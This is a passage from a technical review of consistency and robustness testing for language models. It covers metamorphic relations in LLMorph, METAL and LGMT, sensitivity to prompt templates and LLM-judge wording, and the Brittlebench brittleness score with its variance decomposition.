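Many of the 191 relations overlap because Cho and colleagues kept variants separate. For example, they have separate entries for replacing any word with a synonym, replacing only nouns, and replacing words only in the premise of an inference problem. The number of relations for a task doesn't show how thoroughly researchers have studied it. Sentiment analysis has the most relations, 32, but 20 of them come from one paper, while the 24 for translation come from 14 papers.

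### One test from start to finish

Suppose a natural language inference task has the premise "A woman is reading on a train" and the hypothesis "A woman is travelling to work". The correct label is "neutral", since she could be going anywhere, but LLMorph uses only the relation that a paraphrase should leave the label unchanged.

LLMorph first has a language model paraphrase the premise, perhaps as "A woman reads during a train journey". It then sends the original pair and the edited pair to the model under test in separate calls. Both calls use the same task instructions, because rewording the instructions is a separate kind of test. The test passes if both labels are "neutral" and fails if the label changes from "neutral" to "entailment", as happened with GPT-4 in the earlier case of the man who could have been playing at home. LLMorph also runs the test with only the hypothesis paraphrased,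 and with both sentences paraphrased.

Simple code makes the edits for 15 of the 36 relations. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2, an open model, for the more complex edits, partly because OpenAI limited how fast they could send requests to GPT-4. They did not formally validate Hermes 2's edits, and it was also one of the models under test.

### Failure rates on three models

The other two models were GPT-4 and Llama 3. Cho and colleagues took 1,000 items from each of four datasets, which covered questions about a passage, inference problems, film reviews and relation extraction, in which the model states how two people or things in a text are related. They ran 561,267 tests, each comparing a model's output on an original text with its output on one or more edited versions.

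The average failure rate was 18%. GPT-4 failed 14% of its tests, Llama 3 18% and Hermes 2 21%. Failure rates varied more between tasks than between models, from 12% in question answering to 32% in relation extraction, and varied most between metamorphic relations.

| Edit | Expected output | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two entities in a one-way relation | opposite relation | 80% |
| Remove keywords | different | 39% |
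| Replace words with antonyms | different | 27% |
| Add a negation | different | 27% |
| Keyboard typos | same | 21% |
| Replace words with synonyms | same | 19% |
| Paraphrase | same | 17% |
| Add spaces | same | 12% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence at the end | same | 11% |
| Change capitals | same | 10% |
| **No edit** | same | 10% |
| Link two inferences (A implies B, B implies C) | A and C not contradictory | 0% |

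The row with no edit works as a control, because LLMorph sent the same text twice. The two outputs still failed to match in 10% of tests. Changing capitals or adding an irrelevant sentence produced about the same failure rate, so ordinary variation between runs may explain many of those failures. The comparison is not exact, because relation extraction, where failures are common, seems to make up a larger share of the tests with no edit.

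The 0% in the last row comes from a lenient rule. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, so the correct label is "entailment". But the rule forbids only "contradiction", so a model that wrongly answers "neutral" still passes.

All three models are now old (the GPT-4 version dates from November 2023), so these rates can't be applied to current systems. The problems with the method still largely apply, because they come mostly from the edits and the way LLMorph compares outputs.

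### Checking the reports by hand

For the hand check, Cho and colleagues drew three reported failures at random from each combination of model, task and relation. The three of them divided up the resulting 967 reports and judged 62% to be real faults and 38% to be false positives. (Their paper's introduction gives the number of reports as 937, as does Terragni (2026) in *From Untestable to Testable*, a magazine column about the method.) *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), the paper describing the tool, gives a false positive rate of 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

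The most common cause was a bad edit. One misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which Cho and colleagues judged too distorted to require the same answer. Some readers would probably still guess "capital", so the hand check may be wrong too. Hermes 2 can also change a text too little when the relation requires a different output, in which case a model that repeats its answer may be right.

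Swapping in synonyms is a more reliable test for some tasks than for others. Changing "tallest building" to "highest building" leaves a question about buildings intact. But LLMorph asks for sentiment as a number and allows a difference of only 0.1, so a model can fail for scoring "The movie was superb" a little above "The movie was great", even though the two sentences do differ in sentiment. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), uses "good" and "excellent" as its example of synonyms that should leave the output unchanged. That works if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative, but not if the model gives a score.

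Other false positives came from how LLMorph compared outputs. Inference tests had none of these, because the model picks one of three labels. In question answering, 31% of the false positives arose because LLMorph treated "unknown" and a reply with the same meaning as different answers. In relation extraction, 24% arose because more than one answer was correct. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gives one answer and then the other has made no mistake.

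This makes the 80% failure rate for swapped entities hard to trust. Cho and colleagues recommend the relation to developers as one with many failures and few false positives, but they also suspect that their comparison rejects valid answers on this same relation. Judged by the dataset's labels, the models also got about 87% of the original relation extraction texts wrong before any edit. It is more likely that the comparison rejected many correct answers than that GPT-4 and Llama 3 were so bad at the task.

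Even a real inconsistency can be hard to interpret. In an example from the tool paper, GPT-4o received the sentence "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and a question about which geological features glaciers form, with instructions to use only the information given. It answered "unknown", but after LLMorph added some spaces, it answered "cirque". Cho and colleagues call the first answer correct on the grounds that cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. But glaciers do carve out cirques, so the second answer is true, and it is wrong here only because the sentence provided doesn't contain that fact.

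### What an 18% failure rate means after correction

A simple correction multiplies the failure rate by the share of reports that were real faults: 0.18 × 0.62 ≈ 0.11. On this estimate the models really contradicted the relation in about 11% of tests. The exact calculation would be

$$\text{true failure rate}=\frac{\sum_c n_c\,\lambda_c\,p_c}{\sum_c n_c}$$

where c runs over the combinations of model, task and relation, n_c is the number of tests in each, λ_c is the failure rate and p_c is the share of reports that were real. Because Cho and colleagues sampled every combination equally, the 62% is close to a plain average of the p_c. Multiplying the two averages gives the right answer only if combinations with high failure rates have as many real faults among their reports as the others. Relation extraction had the highest failure rate and was also one of the two tasks with the most false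 positives, so the true figure may be below 11%.

Some of those real faults are also unstable. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. About 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs, and 28% failed every time. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, although more than a third of the tests failed in five runs or fewer. Repeating a test doesn't filter out false positives either, because a bad edit is still there on every run. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of the real faults failed all ten times, compared with 46% of the false positives that came from bad edits.

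The failure rate also leaves out mistakes that a model makes consistently. The datasets have labels, so Cho and colleagues could check the answers to the original texts. In about 27% of tests, the original answer was wrong but the relation held, usually because the model made a similar mistake on the edited text. In about 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation failed. The relations therefore flagged only about a quarter of the wrong answers. In another 11% of tests, the original answer was right but the relation failed. Checking the original answers against the labels would have missed these cases, though some must be false positives.

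Terragni suggests that a company choose five to ten relations that suit its product, run them whenever the model or the prompt changes, and look for a jump in failures. This use depends less on the exact rate. A jump is still informative if the share of false positives stays roughly constant, but less so if the company replaces the model that writes the edits at the same time.

### METAL and the CheckList edits

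Ten of LLMorph's relations come from *METAL* (Hyun, Guo and Babar, 2023), an earlier framework with five templates for relations, such as "the output for the original text equals the output for the edited text". Its software filled in the task and the edit, producing 273 relations from 13 basic edits. *METAL* tested GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Google's PaLM on six tasks. The models generally failed more often when writing text than when choosing a label, and Llama 2 failed 99% of the tests on summaries.

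Hyun and colleagues did not check the failures by hand, so nobody knows how many were false positives. They did notice that language models sometimes made terrible edits. "What's really bad for the body but people keep doing it?" became "What's truly regretful for the dead body simply people go along set it?" To allow for this, they multiplied the failure rate of each relation by a score for how similar the edited texts were to the originals:

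$$\text{effectiveness}=\text{failure rate}\times\text{edit quality}$$

This makes garbled edits count for less but, like the measures in TextFlint's validator, it can miss a reversal of meaning.

In *Test It Before You Trust It*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) adapted CheckList's capabilities to in-context learning, where a model learns a task from examples in the prompt. They edited 50 chat messages for sentiment analysis and 50 yes-or-no questions, mostly by hand, and gave them to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The table shows the percentage of tests each model failed when the prompt contained no examples and, for the questions, no background facts.

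| Edit | Sentiment, GPT-4o | Sentiment, Gemini | Questions, GPT-4o | Questions, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 16 | 16 | 24 | 26 |
| Typo | 16 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Gender or ethnicity added | 14 | 10 | 28 | 30 |
| Negation | 12 | 22 | 34 | 40 |

With 50 items, a failure rate of 16% has a margin of error of about ten points, so most of the differences between the models could be chance. Adding examples to the prompt had no consistent effect. Adding background facts helped much more, cutting GPT-4o's failures on negated questions from 34% to 16%, though Gemini still failed 36% of them.

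Some of the failures are convincing. Gemini answered that the United States Military Academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis, then gave the opposite answer when the question contained the typo "scleorsis". Others may be false positives. GPT-4o changed its answer about whether California's Orange County requires airplanes to be quiet when "quiet" became "silent", but a rule that airplanes must be quiet doesn't require them to be silent. It also changed its answer about fitting every US Chief Justice on a Boeing 737 when the question specified female Chief Justices. The United States had never had a female Chief Justice when the study appeared, so the edited question was about an empty group.

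The negation results are especially hard to interpret. Racharak and colleagues define the relation so that adding a negation reverses the answer, but their example changes "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "Would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami?", where the two negatives cancel out and the answer stays the same.

These are new sentences in CheckList's categories. *Can ChatGPT Replace Traditional KBQA Models?* (2023) likewise rebuilt the three test types for questions that a database of facts can answer. Its invariance test checks whether a model is consistently right or consistently wrong on a question, a misspelled version and a paraphrase, so it needs labels, unlike LLMorph. Luz de Araujo and Roth came closest to rerunning the original suites. They gave CheckList's own cases to ChatGPT and six other models, with written rules in the prompt.

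### Logical rules on newer models

In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models with relations meant to avoid bad edits. They argue that word edits often break a chain of reasoning by accident. Changing "My car has four wheels" to "My vehicle has four wheels", for instance, removes the support for the conclusion "I own a car". They therefore start from logic problems already written as formulas. The software rewrites a formula using a law of logic, and a language model translates the result into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". The model under test must say whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given the premises, and its answer should stay the same after the rewrite.

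On 3,091 pairs of problems, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave inconsistent answers for 20.8%, GPT-5.2 for 26.8% and DeepSeek Reasoner for 29.4%. The other three models fell in between. Reordering, repeating or otherwise rearranging the premises caused the fewest failures, with an average rate of 16.3%. Changes to the conclusion caused the most, at 33.8%, though some of these produce odd English. One adds "or five times five equals one" to a conclusion, which doesn't change its truth but could confuse a human reader too.

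These rates are higher than GPT-4's 14% in LLMorph, but the problems were also harder, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are less consistent. GPT-5.2 solved only 73.3% of the problems in their original form. It solved both versions in 56.8% of pairs. In another 16.4% it was wrong both times in the same way, which a consistency test can't detect. GPT-5.2's rate of inconsistent answers fell to 18.6% when the prompt included worked examples with reasoning.

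Zhou and colleagues put their share of false reports at 1.38%, far below the 38% in LLMorph's hand check, but the two checks were very different. Zhou and colleagues sampled 360 reports and used GPT-5.4 to screen them for faulty translations. People then checked the 54 it flagged and found four translation errors. One further false report came from misreading a model's output. The paper describes no human check of the other 306, so any errors GPT-5.4 missed would have counted as genuine failures. Starting from formulas probably still reduces false positives a great deal, but it works only for texts that a formula can represent, which excludes most reviews and conversations.

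### Comparing free-text outputs

Two good summaries of a text are rarely identical, so testers usually turn each output into a vector with a sentence encoder and compute the cosine similarity. Under LLMorph's default settings, two outputs count as the same if their similarity is at least 0.8 and as different if it is at most 0.4. Cho and colleagues chose these limits to retain 75% of the real faults in a preliminary sample. A pair with a similarity of 0.6 counts as neither, so it fails whether the relation requires the outputs to be the same or different.

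Hyun and colleagues compare summaries sentence by sentence and average the similarities, with a threshold of 0.6. They also test lists of the ten most important points in a text. For each point in the first list, their software finds the most similar point in the second and counts how many places the point has moved. The test allows an average shift of up to two places.

Average similarity can hide a serious change. For example, two five-sentence summaries of a drug trial might share four identical sentences but give opposite conclusions in the fifth. Even if the fifth pair's similarity were only 0.5, the average would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9, which would pass easily. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, with outputs that stay similar overall but change a name, a number or a conclusion. Their training method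 splits both outputs into segments, matches them up and penalises the segments whose meaning has shifted most. A tester could adapt this idea by using the lowest similarity instead of the average. The summaries would then score 0.5 and fail, although this test could still miss a dropped "not" in other cases.

Entailment is a stricter criterion. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) filters out bad edits before testing by using a natural language inference model to check that the original and edited texts imply each other. Both directions matter because "The dinner was great and cheap" implies "The dinner was great", but the shorter sentence omits the price. The same two-way check could be applied to a model's outputs. The method checks separately for natural wording, because inference models tend not to detect bad grammar.

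Testers now also use LLM judges for this comparison. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna decides whether a model's answer to a negated question repeats its answer to the original. A judge can recognise that "unknown" and "the passage doesn't say" are equivalent, which LLMorph's similarity score might miss. But judges need testing too, and *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does this by perturbing the responses they score. A reliable judge should change its verdict when a response's meaning is reversed, but not when only the wording or blank lines change.

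## Rewording the instructions: sensitivity and the scoring method

LLMorph edits the input text and keeps the task instructions fixed. Testers can also keep the input fixed and reword the instructions, because an instruction-tuned model needs a prompt template and there are many reasonable ways to write one. The same template surrounds every question in a test, so an unlucky wording could lower the whole score, whereas a typo in one review can spoil only one answer.

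### Parts of a template that testers edit

The examples below use the earlier question about forms of precipitation, where the correct answer is "wind".

| Part of the template | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Select the correct answer. | Identify the option that best answers the question. |
| Option labels | A) wind | 1. wind |
| Separator | Answer: | Answer - |
| Capitals | Question | QUESTION |
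| Order of options | "Wind" comes first. | "Wind" comes last. |

All of these edits preserve the meaning, though a tester who moves "wind" has to update the answer key. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the order of the options affects which one a model picks. Some templates also include worked examples, which a tester can swap or rearrange. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a project called DOVE that varied the examples together with the separators, option labels and wording.

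### Large effects in 2023 and 2024

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made 4,788 altered prompts for *PromptRobust* by editing only the instruction. They changed letters, replaced words, added irrelevant text, or imitated the English of people with a different first language. Replacing words lowered scores the most, by an average of 31% or 33% of the original score, depending on the tool. Changing letters lowered scores by 17% or 21%, and adding irrelevant text by 11% or 12%. The paper's introduction gives 39% for word edits, which doesn't match its table. Across all the edits, Vicuna-13B lost 69% of its score and GPT-4 only 8%, but GPT-4 had an easier test because Zhu and colleagues reused prompts they had developed against ChatGPT.

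These losses are closer to worst cases than to typical ones because the tools search for edits that make a model fail. One of the tools was TextFooler, whose synonyms had scored poorly for preserving meaning in the human evaluation by Morris and colleagues.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the wording fixed and changed only separators, spacing, capitals and option labels. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks and measured the spread between the best and worst accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. Trying more formats can widen the spread but never narrow it, so it is a poor guide to accuracy with a typical format.

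In a task with four possible labels, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the model was probably giving one rare label almost every time under the first format. The format also affected comparisons between models. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the trailing model would lead by at least two points under a different format.

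Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions. For most tasks they had GPT-3.5 write more than 200 versions and removed the faulty ones by hand. They ran about 6.5 million tests on 20 models and 39 tasks. For 25 of the tasks, they measured how similar the model rankings were across different wordings, and found strong agreement on only two.

The effects were hard to predict. In an instruction to write a word that "excludes" a given letter, changing the verb to "lacks" raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81%, but lowered the smaller Flan-T5-large's from 54% to 12%. In another case, changing a comma to a colon raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, from 8% to 85%. With sample words filled in, the two versions are:

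- Which word is a rhyme for "cat", "hat" or "dog"?
- Which word is a rhyme for "cat": "hat" or "dog"?

The first version seems to be a request for a word that rhymes with any of the three, so "bat" would be a sensible reply. The edit therefore changes the meaning as well as the punctuation, and part of the 77-point difference may be a false positive.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing with many wordings and summarizing the scores in a way that suits the use. A company that will always use the same template can use the best score, while a developer who can't control the wording should use the average. Falcon-7B's best score on a rhyming task was 74%, but its average across wordings was 17%. Their combined score multiplies the best score by one minus the gap between the best and the average, which gives Falcon-7B 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.32.

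### Whether the models or the scoring caused it

Sclar and colleagues scored a model either by its top-ranked option or by whether its reply began with the expected answer. Changing one feature of a format, such as a space, moved accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when they checked the reply, but in 11% when they ranked the options. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on the tasks they took from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests.

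Hua and colleagues examined how much of the reported sensitivity comes from such rules. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used three multiple-choice benchmarks and three with free answers, with twelve templates for each benchmark. The multiple-choice templates varied in their instructions, option labels and requested form of reply, but always listed the options in the same order. They scored the results once by fixed rules, where a benchmark had them, and once with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

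A fixed scoring rule can mark down a right answer because of its wording. On NarrativeQA, a test about stories, the rule measures word overlap. If the model writes "Fifty years" and the answer key has "50 years", one of the two words matches, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. A judge that treats the two phrases as equivalent gives full marks. Under the overlap rule, if one template leads the model to write "fifty" and another leads it to write "50", the templates get different scores for the same answer.

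Multiple-choice questions were marked by log-likelihood scoring, which can fail in a different way. One template tells the model to reply "I have chosen option [choice]". The most likely next word is then "I", but the scoring compares only the probabilities of the listed answers. These may all be very unlikely, and their order may have little to do with what the model would have chosen. The model writes nothing under log-likelihood scoring, so switching to a judge changes how the model answers as well as how Hua and colleagues mark the answer.

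To measure whether templates agree on the ranking of K models, they used Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

Here d_k is the difference between model k's ranks under two templates. If four models keep the same order, ρ is 1. If two neighbours swap places, two of the differences are 1 and ρ falls to 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The table gives the average over all pairs of templates.

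| Benchmark | Models compared | Fixed rules | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | all 7 | no rule available | 0.81 |

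On ARC-Challenge, the judge removed nearly all the disagreement about rankings. The standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the twelve templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Under log-likelihood scoring its accuracy had ranged from 25% to 90%. (The paper's text also gives a range of 17 points with the judge, but twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, or 0.035.)

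The MATH result is some of the best evidence for the paper's argument because it doesn't depend on a judge. The benchmark's scoring rules use algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, and they gave rankings as stable as the judge's. Newer models also can't be the whole explanation, because the standard deviation for Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023, fell from 0.14 to 0.02 when the judge replaced the fixed rules.

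The evidence from GPQA is weaker. With the judge, the correlation among the four open models reached only 0.50, so the template still affected their order considerably. The correlation rose to 0.90 with all seven models, probably because the commercial models are so far ahead that changing the template rarely affects their rank.

### Stable averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues also had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all twelve templates. The answers came from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice tests and from GPT-4.1-mini for the others. The model was right under every template or wrong under every template on only 73% of the questions.

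| Benchmark | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |

Hua and colleagues cite these figures as evidence that templates have little effect on correctness. But for 27% of the questions, at least one template changed the result. Random sampling can't explain these changes, because the researchers chose the most probable token at every step.

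The small standard deviation on ARC-Challenge doesn't contradict it. Let p_q be the share of templates under which the model gets question q right, and N the number of questions. If the questions vary independently of each other, the standard deviation of accuracy is

$$\text{SD}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{q=1}^{N} p_q(1-p_q)}$$

If 14% of ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions (about 164) are unstable, and the model answers each of these correctly under a random half of the templates, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates is √(164 × 0.25) / 1,172 ≈ 0.0055. Gemma-2's was 0.0046, which is close to what random changes in these answers would produce. The changes mostly cancel out in the average, as they did in Tran's data from *perturber*.

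This may not matter for a benchmark that only ranks models, but a person who asks one of those 164 questions gets a right or wrong answer depending on the template. Hua and colleagues show that much of the reported swing in average accuracy came from the scoring, but they don't show that the models' answers are insensitive to wording.

Studies that reword the question itself have found similar instability. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave inconsistent answers across paraphrases for 15% to 30% of questions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found that paraphrasing also lowered accuracy, by 6 to 10 points for two 7-billion-parameter models on ARC.

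*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how small prompt changes affected the output scores of 50 open models, without marking their answers. Sensitivity was lower in larger models, in fine-tuned models and when the prompt included examples. Because no answers were marked, a marking rule can't explain these differences, but a change in a model's scores doesn't always change its answer.

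### Judges are sensitive to wording too

An LLM judge also works from a prompt, so replacing fixed rules with a judge may move the problem to the judge's instructions. In reply to Hua and colleagues, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) raise this point in *JudgeSense*. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two versions of the instruction. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

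A judge can contradict itself even when the prompt doesn't change, so they also repeated each prompt exactly. With A and B as the two wordings, the effect of rewording is

$$\Delta = \text{agreement}(A,B)-\text{agreement}(A,A)$$

For example, Llama-3-8B gave the same rating for a summary's coherence every time the prompt was identical, but only 66.8% of the time when the wording changed, so Δ was −33.2 points. This subtraction can mislead if a judge is already inconsistent on identical prompts, because its agreement has less room to fall. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out results where a judge repeated its rating on identical prompts less than 90% of the time. The table shows averages over the remaining judges.

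| Judge's task | Permitted answers | Agreement lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | yes or no | 5.7 |
| Pick the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 |

They had set two points as the smallest loss that matters in practice. After they allowed for the similarity of judges from the same company, only the first two losses were clearly larger than two points. Much of the coherence loss is due to the five-point scale. When they grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss shrank to 7.4 points.

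The team withdrew the benchmark's April 2026 version after reviewers found serious errors. One instruction reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which made the judges look less consistent than they were. The new version fixes this but includes no OpenAI models, and nobody outside the team has checked that its paired instructions call for the same judgement.

These results only partly undermine the work of Hua and colleagues. They used the same judging instruction for every template of a benchmark, so its wording can't have caused differences between templates. Their judge's task was also easier than most in *JudgeSense*, because the judge could compare each reply with the correct answer. Its verdicts on ARC-Challenge matched the students' almost perfectly, and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge gave nearly the same scores. On NarrativeQA, where answers are short phrases, agreement with the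 students was weaker (0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But Hua and colleagues didn't reword the judge's instructions, so their results can't show how much the scores depend on that wording.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, reworded instructions for judges, including some that were given the correct answer. Their 825 conditions combine 33 pairings of a dataset and a judging task with five models and five wordings. On the same scale, agreement between wordings averaged 0.40 (the figure in the paper's table; its text has 0.24), while repeating a fixed prompt gave 0.89. For judges that compared an answer with the correct one, agreement between wordings averaged 0.47, ranging from 0.20 for Qwen3-VL to 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B.

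Some of the rewordings may have changed the task slightly. One uses "understandable" as the standard for a response and another uses "clear and easy to comprehend", which sounds stricter. Human annotators who worked from the reworded instructions still reached an agreement of 0.80, so differences in meaning probably don't explain everything. The paper describes the human figures as rescaled from 0 to 1, and if it didn't also rescale the judges' figures, the real gap is smaller.

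The average again understates the instability. The choice of wording changed the correlation between the judges' scores and human ratings by at most 0.02, even though many individual verdicts changed. The ranking of four models did not change on one set of conversations, but on SQuAD, a question-answering test where the judge had the correct answers, 43% of the models' positions changed between wordings, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. Agreement on individual SQuAD answers was among the highest in the study, so the four models probably scored close enough for a few changed verdicts to reorder them.

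*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested whether repeating a judgement solves the problem. Two judges each compared responses to ten questions, repeating each comparison 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts. In 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, the response that won most often under one prompt lost under the other. Repetition removes random variation but not any bias from the wording.

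Combining results from several wordings of a prompt matches human ratings better than using just one. When Subasic and colleagues averaged the scores from five versions, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.42–0.49 to about 0.54. Accepting a verdict only if more than half the versions agreed gave correlations of up to 0.63. Part of that gain probably comes from leaving out the hardest cases, because 41% of items on scales with more than two values had no such majority.

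### A study of 132,000 prompts

Xie and colleagues used an LLM judge to study sensitivity on a much larger scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each of 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, mathematics and creative writing ten times. Two rewrites were paraphrases, two added irrelevant background, two changed the style, two made the instruction vaguer and two added typos or messy layout. Qwen-plus answered the originals and the rewrites, 132,000 prompts in total, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

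For each instruction they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the eleven scores, and fitted a line:

$$\mu = 93.60-1.083\,\sigma,\qquad R^2=0.70$$

So an instruction with a standard deviation of 5 would have an expected mean of about 88, and one with a standard deviation of 20 would have an expected mean of about 72. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law and conclude that instructions that produce better answers are also more robust.

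Some of this relationship follows from the arithmetic. If all eleven answers score 90, the mean is 90 and the standard deviation is 0. If one of them scores 20 instead, the mean drops to about 84 and the standard deviation rises to about 20. When most answers are good, a single failure lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation, whatever caused the failure.

The scoring also exaggerates small differences. The judge saw all eleven answers together, with instructions to use the whole scale and give different scores to answers that differed only slightly. It compared every answer with the original instruction, even when the model had received a vaguer one. If the original gave an exact requirement and the rewrite said "roughly", an answer could satisfy the rewrite and still lose points. The study therefore can't show whether the models or the scoring cause the variation, although it avoids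 the fixed rules that Hua and colleagues criticise.

Xie and colleagues then built a tool that adds technical terms and explicit directions to a prompt. For coding tasks, it lowered the standard deviation of the judge's scores from 13.0 to 7.7 and raised the mean from 77.2 to 83.2. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the mean also fell, from 78.9 to 72.6. In one example, the tool took a request for a Python function that sorts a list and specified the QuickSort method. This rules out other correct ways of sorting, so the answers would vary less even if the model were still as sensitive to wording.

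## Brittlebench: noisy questions given to frontier models

Hua and colleagues varied the template and kept the question fixed. But users also make mistakes in the question, or paste it in with stray characters around it. To measure the effect of such noise, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, applied fifteen edits to well-known benchmarks and tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They also proposed a brittleness score, the share of the variance in a model's correctness that arises between versions of the same item. The figures here come from the October 2026 version.

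### Four families of edits

The taxonomy sorts edits by the part of the prompt they change. The illustrative examples below are based on the question "Which gas do plants absorb from the air?"

| Family | Edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level | typos, dropped function words, spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words, split words | Which gas do pla nts absorb from the air? |
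| Padding | five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end | """""Which gas do plants absorb from the air?""""" |
| Added context | a persona, an emotional appeal, an augmented paraphrase | This matters a lot to me. Which gas do plants absorb from the air? |
| Paraphrase | new words, new sentence structure, free rewording | What gas do plants take in from the air? |

Brittlebench's four families are easier to report on than the eleven in *perturber*, but the edits within a family are less alike. For example, the word-level family includes both spaces around punctuation and heavy typos, which do very different amounts of damage.

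Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA (mathematical word problems) and LogiQA (logic puzzles). The other two are GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Romanou and colleagues ran these two benchmarks on only two of the open models.

In the multiple-choice tests, a model could reason in writing but had to put its chosen letter inside a tag, and the software read only that letter. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably explains why it scored lower on the unedited questions (74.0%) than Qwen3-4B (75.7%), a far smaller model. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how GPT-5 performs with more reasoning.

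### Splitting the variance

Some questions are hard however a user types them, while others depend on the version. The brittleness score separates these two sources of variation. Let Y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, let p_d be the share of versions of item d that it gets right, and let μ be its overall accuracy. The distance of any one result from the average has two parts:

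$$Y-\mu=(p_d-\mu)+(Y-p_d)$$

The first is the distance of the item from the overall average, and the second is the distance of this version from the item's own average. Squaring both sides and averaging over all items and versions gives the variance. The cross term disappears because the differences Y − p_d average zero within each item. Since Y can only be 0 or 1, the rest simplifies to

$$\underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_d\big[(p_d-\mu)^2\big]}_{\text{item part}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_d\big[p_d(1-p_d)\big]}_{\text{prompt part}}$$

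The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total. Here is the calculation for four items, each under four prompts:

| Item | Results under the four prompts | p_d | (p_d − μ)² | p_d(1 − p_d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1.00 | 0.191 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 0 1 0 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 0 | 0.00 | 0.316 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 1 0 | 0.75 | 0.035 | 0.188 |
| **Average** | | 0.5625 | 0.137 | 0.109 |

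The total variance is 0.5625 × 0.4375 = 0.246, which equals 0.137 + 0.109. The brittleness score is 0.109 / 0.246, or 44%. Only items 2 and 4 contribute to the prompt part, because the other two have the same result under every prompt.

The prompt part of the variance combines two effects that a tester may want to separate. The first is that some prompts are worse overall. Accuracy under the four prompts in the example is 75%, 50%, 75% and 25%, which gives a variance of 0.043. The remaining 0.066 comes from particular prompts affecting particular items, and much of it would cancel out in an average. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) splits the variance more fully, with a separate term for each of these effects.

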